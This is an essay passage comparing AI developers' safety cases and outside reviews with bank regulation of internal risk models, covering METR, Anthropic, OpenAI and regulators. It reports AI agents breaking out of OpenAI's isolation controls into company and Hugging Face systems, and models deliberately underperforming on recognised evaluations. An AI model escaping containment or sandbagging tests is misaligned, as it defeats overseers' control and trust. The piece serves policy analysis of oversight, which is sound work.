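Much of the early technical work came from outside the companies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes templates for safety arguments published by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. One is for showing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, and another is for showing that safeguards would contain a model even if it tried to cause harm.

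OpenAI adopted safety cases after incidents between May and July 2026 in which AI agents in its internal tests got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing the most advanced training runs. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* announced that the company had introduced safety cases. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

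Anthropic's risk reports have had more outside scrutiny. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It found the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it.

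The next report, in August, dealt with that acceleration. In the published version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

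The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

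### What officials can see and reject

METR can criticise these reports but cannot reject them. Officials have stronger powers, though these seldom depend on the quality of a safety case.

In the European Union, a company that puts one of the most powerful general-purpose models on the market has to test it, report on it to officials and tell them about serious incidents. For models it uses only internally, the main document is its general safety framework. The company also decides which later changes require a new assessment. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month.

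California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers internal use and requires regular summaries of the risks, but it does not define the key word "extensively" or specify which changes to a system require a new disclosure between reports. OpenAI wrote its May 2026 governance framework to meet both the Californian and the European rules. The framework covers its released models and, in some cases, internal models that might get around human oversight.

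The federal government has no formal licensing system for AI models. An executive order of June 2026 called for voluntary access to the top models before release. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models and did not let them return until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the outcome as de facto licensing.

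American and European officials can therefore stop a model, but a developer does not need them to approve its safety case first. Buhl and colleagues point out that operators of nuclear plants, petrochemical installations and railways often do need such approval, as banks did for IRB.

### What the two arrangements share

Several papers compare AI regulation with bank regulation. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows six mechanisms from Basel III. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, use bank supervision as a model for checking AI developers. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes an industry-funded regulator under government supervision, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. None of them compares a developer's safety case with a bank's internal model, so the detailed comparison that follows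 is an inference from the two records, and others have done little to test it.

Banks and AI developers both have information about their own risks that regulators lack. For this reason, the Institute of Economic Affairs considered it "not at all imprudent" to use banks' approved models, provided that the banks' incentives did not bias the results. An AI developer has an even bigger advantage, because an unreleased AI model exists only inside the company that built it, whereas several banks may lend to the same borrower and form their own views of it.

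The firm's own estimate also affects how much the rules require of it. Developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds above which the company must add safeguards, and the company normally measures whether its model has reached them. Under IRB, every small reduction in a default estimate lowered the capital a bank had to hold. With a threshold, a lower estimate helps the company mainly when the figure would otherwise fall just above the limit. An estimate of 1.97 against a limit of two therefore deserves a close look, but it does not prove that Anthropic shaded the number. One uncertain estimate cannot reveal a pattern, and economists needed hundreds of thousands of loan records to find one in banks' errors.

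Finally, the checker depends on the firm it checks. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its own conclusions. METR had far better access for its November work, but Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's stated reason, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

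That is a respectable reason, and METR was free to say that redactions had been made and how much they mattered. Outsiders still have to trust METR's conclusion. Bank supervisors also keep banks' data confidential, but they have a legal right to see it and can act on it without the bank's permission.

### Comparing claims with later events

The closest equivalent to backtesting a trading model is checking whether an old safety claim held. Nobody can do this for the final claim that an AI model will not cause a catastrophe, because the event is supposed never to happen. But that claim depends on more ordinary ones, some of which fail often enough to study.

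Anthropic supplied an example in its August report. From May 2025 it had released models with filters designed to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover some of the traffic until April 2026. For eleven months, nobody noticed that a safeguard on which the company's safety argument relied was partly missing. A count of attacks would probably not have revealed the gap. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

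OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's agents circumvented controls intended to isolate them. The agents were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure their hacking skills. A claim that the test environment would contain them was false.

Regulators could make such checks routine by requiring each safety case to list the ordinary claims it depends on, with a date for testing each one. Some of these claims can be tested with simple statistics. To show with 95% confidence that a filter misses fewer than one dangerous request in a thousand, a company needs to test it on about 3,000 such requests without a miss. But this calculation assumes that the test requests are a representative sample of what attackers will try, and attackers look for requests that the sample left out.

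The same commentary also reports that Anthropic's models now score near the maximum on its best task-based tests for automated research. These tests can therefore no longer show that a model falls short of a dangerous level. The company still rated the risk low, but with less confidence than before.

### Several assessors and one model

The Basel Committee learned a lot by having 32 banks rate the same borrowers. The equivalent for AI would be to have several developers or outside assessors separately assess the risks of one model. A wide spread in their ratings would show how much a rating depended on the assessor rather than on the model.

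For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, in a single pilot exercise. One assessor looked at four companies, whereas in the banking exercise many firms rated the same thing. Using one assessor makes comparisons between the companies fairer, but it cannot reveal a mistake in METR's own method.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares more companies, scoring twelve on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It assesses what the companies promise in their published frameworks. This is a useful check but a different kind, because a bank could have had an excellent written policy on credit risk and still have estimated its defaults badly.

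A closer copy of the bank comparisons is now possible. In November 2026 OpenAI gave Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce a place inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. If two of them assessed the same model for the same danger without seeing each other's work, the difference between their answers would give a first idea of how uncertain such judgements are, although close agreement would not prove that the answers were right, as with the banks.

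### A supervisor without a power to stop

Embedded assessors are also the nearest equivalent of bank supervisors. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, citing bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the plan but think it leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A supervisor does not depend on the bank for its pay. Unlike an evaluator who has only a desk and a right to publish, it can also escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and ultimately block a dividend or freeze a product.

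They suggest that developers pay into a common fund, so that no company pays its own assessors. They also suggest a contract that would let the assessors halt a few listed actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents work outside a sealed test environment. They accept that a company could walk away from such a contract when it mattered most, and that the arrangement would eventually need a law. Three of the four authors disclose an interest in the result, because they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

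OpenAI's rules for its assessors address some of the same issues, with procedures for settling disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, and terms for publication. These rules protect the independence of the assessors' opinions, but they do not give assessors the power to stop a training run.

Banking also shows that supervisory powers achieve little if supervisors don't use them. The FSA had ample authority over Northern Rock but gave it the lightest supervision available. Rosenbacke and colleagues add the case of Credit Suisse, whose Swiss supervisor had expressed concerns for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

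Their most original suggestion is that each developer publish how long it took to build a new model and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. A slow review is not necessarily a bad one, but a company accumulates what they call "review debt" if it starts training its next model before the problems found in the last one are resolved.

Recent events support the idea. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. METR's finding about Anthropic's threshold came twelve weeks after the risk report and almost four months after the date to which it applied. That was very quick compared with the European Central Bank's review of banks' models, which took five years, but AI systems can change much more in four months than mortgages do.

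The proposed industry-funded regulator offers another way to find qualified staff, since it could pay market salaries. The obvious objection is that the industry would control it. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* answers that companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that a formal process would at least give government and outsiders a defined role. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the present arrangement is free of capture. Judging by Basel II, however, the industry can still get much of what it wants from a formal process with many consultations.

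### A minimum that ignores the developer's argument

The leverage ratio and the output floor limited the damage from a bad bank model because neither accepted the bank's own estimate. Mehta proposes a direct copy for AI. He would measure how much harm a misbehaving model could do by multiplying three quantities:

- compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train the model. Autonomy and reach are scores between 0 and 1, relative to the industry's most independent and most widely used systems, respectively. A higher result would bring tighter controls, such as more isolation, more audits or a slower release.

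Mehta expects companies to choose favourable scores, as banks chose favourable assumptions. He proposes a standard table from which any trained evaluator would read the same scores, and would have both the company's result and the table's result published. As an invented example, suppose a model's training compute is 100 units and its developer scores autonomy at 0.5 and reach at 0.4, giving a result of 20. If the standard table gives 0.8 and 0.7, the result is 56. A floor at 72.5% of the standard result, the percentage used in banking, would raise the developer's figure from 20 to about 41. Nobody has yet written the table, and Mehta lists a trial at a single company as future work.

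OpenAI has proposed a simpler measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a plan for developers to agree on a series of capability limits and show that adequate safeguards are in place before passing each one. Perplexity would help determine when a model had reached a limit.

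Perplexity, like a bank's total assets, does not depend on how safe the company thinks its product is, which makes it a reasonable trigger. But once a model reaches the limit, the developer still has to argue that its safeguards are adequate, and the proposal does not specify the first threshold or how to pass the check. The leverage ratio goes further because it also sets the minimum capital the bank must have.

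The closest AI equivalent of that part would be a safeguard that applies to every powerful model, whatever its developer believes about it. OpenAI has adopted a few voluntarily. It now runs its most advanced training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These protections would still apply if OpenAI wrongly judged a model harmless. But they could fail, as the isolation controls did in the summer, and OpenAI can also drop them.

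### Where the comparison breaks down

Capital absorbs losses even when a bank's model is wrong, so after 2008 regulators could require more of it without first identifying each model's flaws. AI has no equivalent, because a reserve of money could compensate some victims of an accident but would not stop a dangerous system that had spread or undo a large loss of life. Mehta argues similarly that a central bank can lend to the whole financial system in a panic, but no comparable backstop outside the firm exists for a misaligned AI system that has escaped control.

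Banks also have a common unit for losses and a record of defaults. A euro lost on a mortgage in Spain can be added to one lost on a company loan in Germany, and borrowers default every month. Behn and colleagues used such records to show that German banks' estimates were too low. AI developers can study plenty of minor incidents, but they have no record of the catastrophes that their safety cases are mainly about. Anthropic's ratings of "low" and "very low" do not correspond to any measured frequency, so an outsider cannot tell whether the move from "very low" to "low" in its August assessment of misalignment means twice the risk or a hundred times the risk.

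It is hard to see how a regulator would calculate a floor without a record or a unit. The output floor is based on standardised risk weights, which are crude but rest on decades of lending. Mehta concedes that his own metrics could look like "estimates layered on estimates" and provide false assurance. He would treat them as instruments to calibrate in trials. That is the right approach, but it means the metrics cannot yet do for AI what the output floor does for banks. A common standard also brings the danger, which the Institute of Economic Affairs raised about the Basel rules, that everyone will make the same mistake because they use the same criteria.

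An AI model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Mehta cites evidence that advanced models can deliberately do worse on evaluations they recognise. Borrowers hide bad news from banks too, but a borrower who cannot pay eventually misses a payment, which reveals the problem. A model that conceals an ability during testing may give no such sign until it uses the ability. This is a more serious problem for a safety case based on what a model cannot do than a short run of data was for a bank.

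Investors and lenders also watch banks more closely than they watch AI developers. Lenders can charge a weak bank more or refuse to renew its loans, and its share price may fall before its reported capital does. These reactions often come late, and Northern Rock's lenders reacted all at once. But Mehta is right that AI developers have no counterparties who constantly reprice the danger that their systems pose to other people. AI developers' investors have reason to care about the much narrower risk of lawsuits and lost sales.

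Some of the differences make AI safety cases easier to review than bank models. A safety case has to set out its reasoning, whereas a bank's default estimate was a single number from a complicated system and told an outsider little about how the bank had reached it. Without needing five years of outcomes, METR was able to say that Anthropic's February conclusion was right, that the evidence for it was weak, and that one survey answer was in the wrong column. There are also only a handful of leading developers, while European supervisors had hundreds of models to approve, so a competent body with the staff and access could examine each case thoroughly.

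The developers have also behaved somewhat differently from banks. Anthropic published the gap in its own filters and raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, whereas a bank that lowered its risk estimates to save capital had no reason to draw attention to it. Such voluntary candour has some value, but a company can stop offering it when competition gets harder. The public version of the same August report also gave a firmer figure for research acceleration than the private version did.

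The last difference is legal. Banks needed approval to use their own models, so officials could refuse and require the rulebook's risk weights instead, though many approved poor models anyway. Officials generally cannot block an AI developer from releasing a system because its safety case is poor, and most internal use needs no approval at all. Legislatures could change this, though they could not supply the missing record of catastrophes. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and backed two Californian bills, one to build up independent safety assessments of AI systems and the other to set standards for AI auditors.
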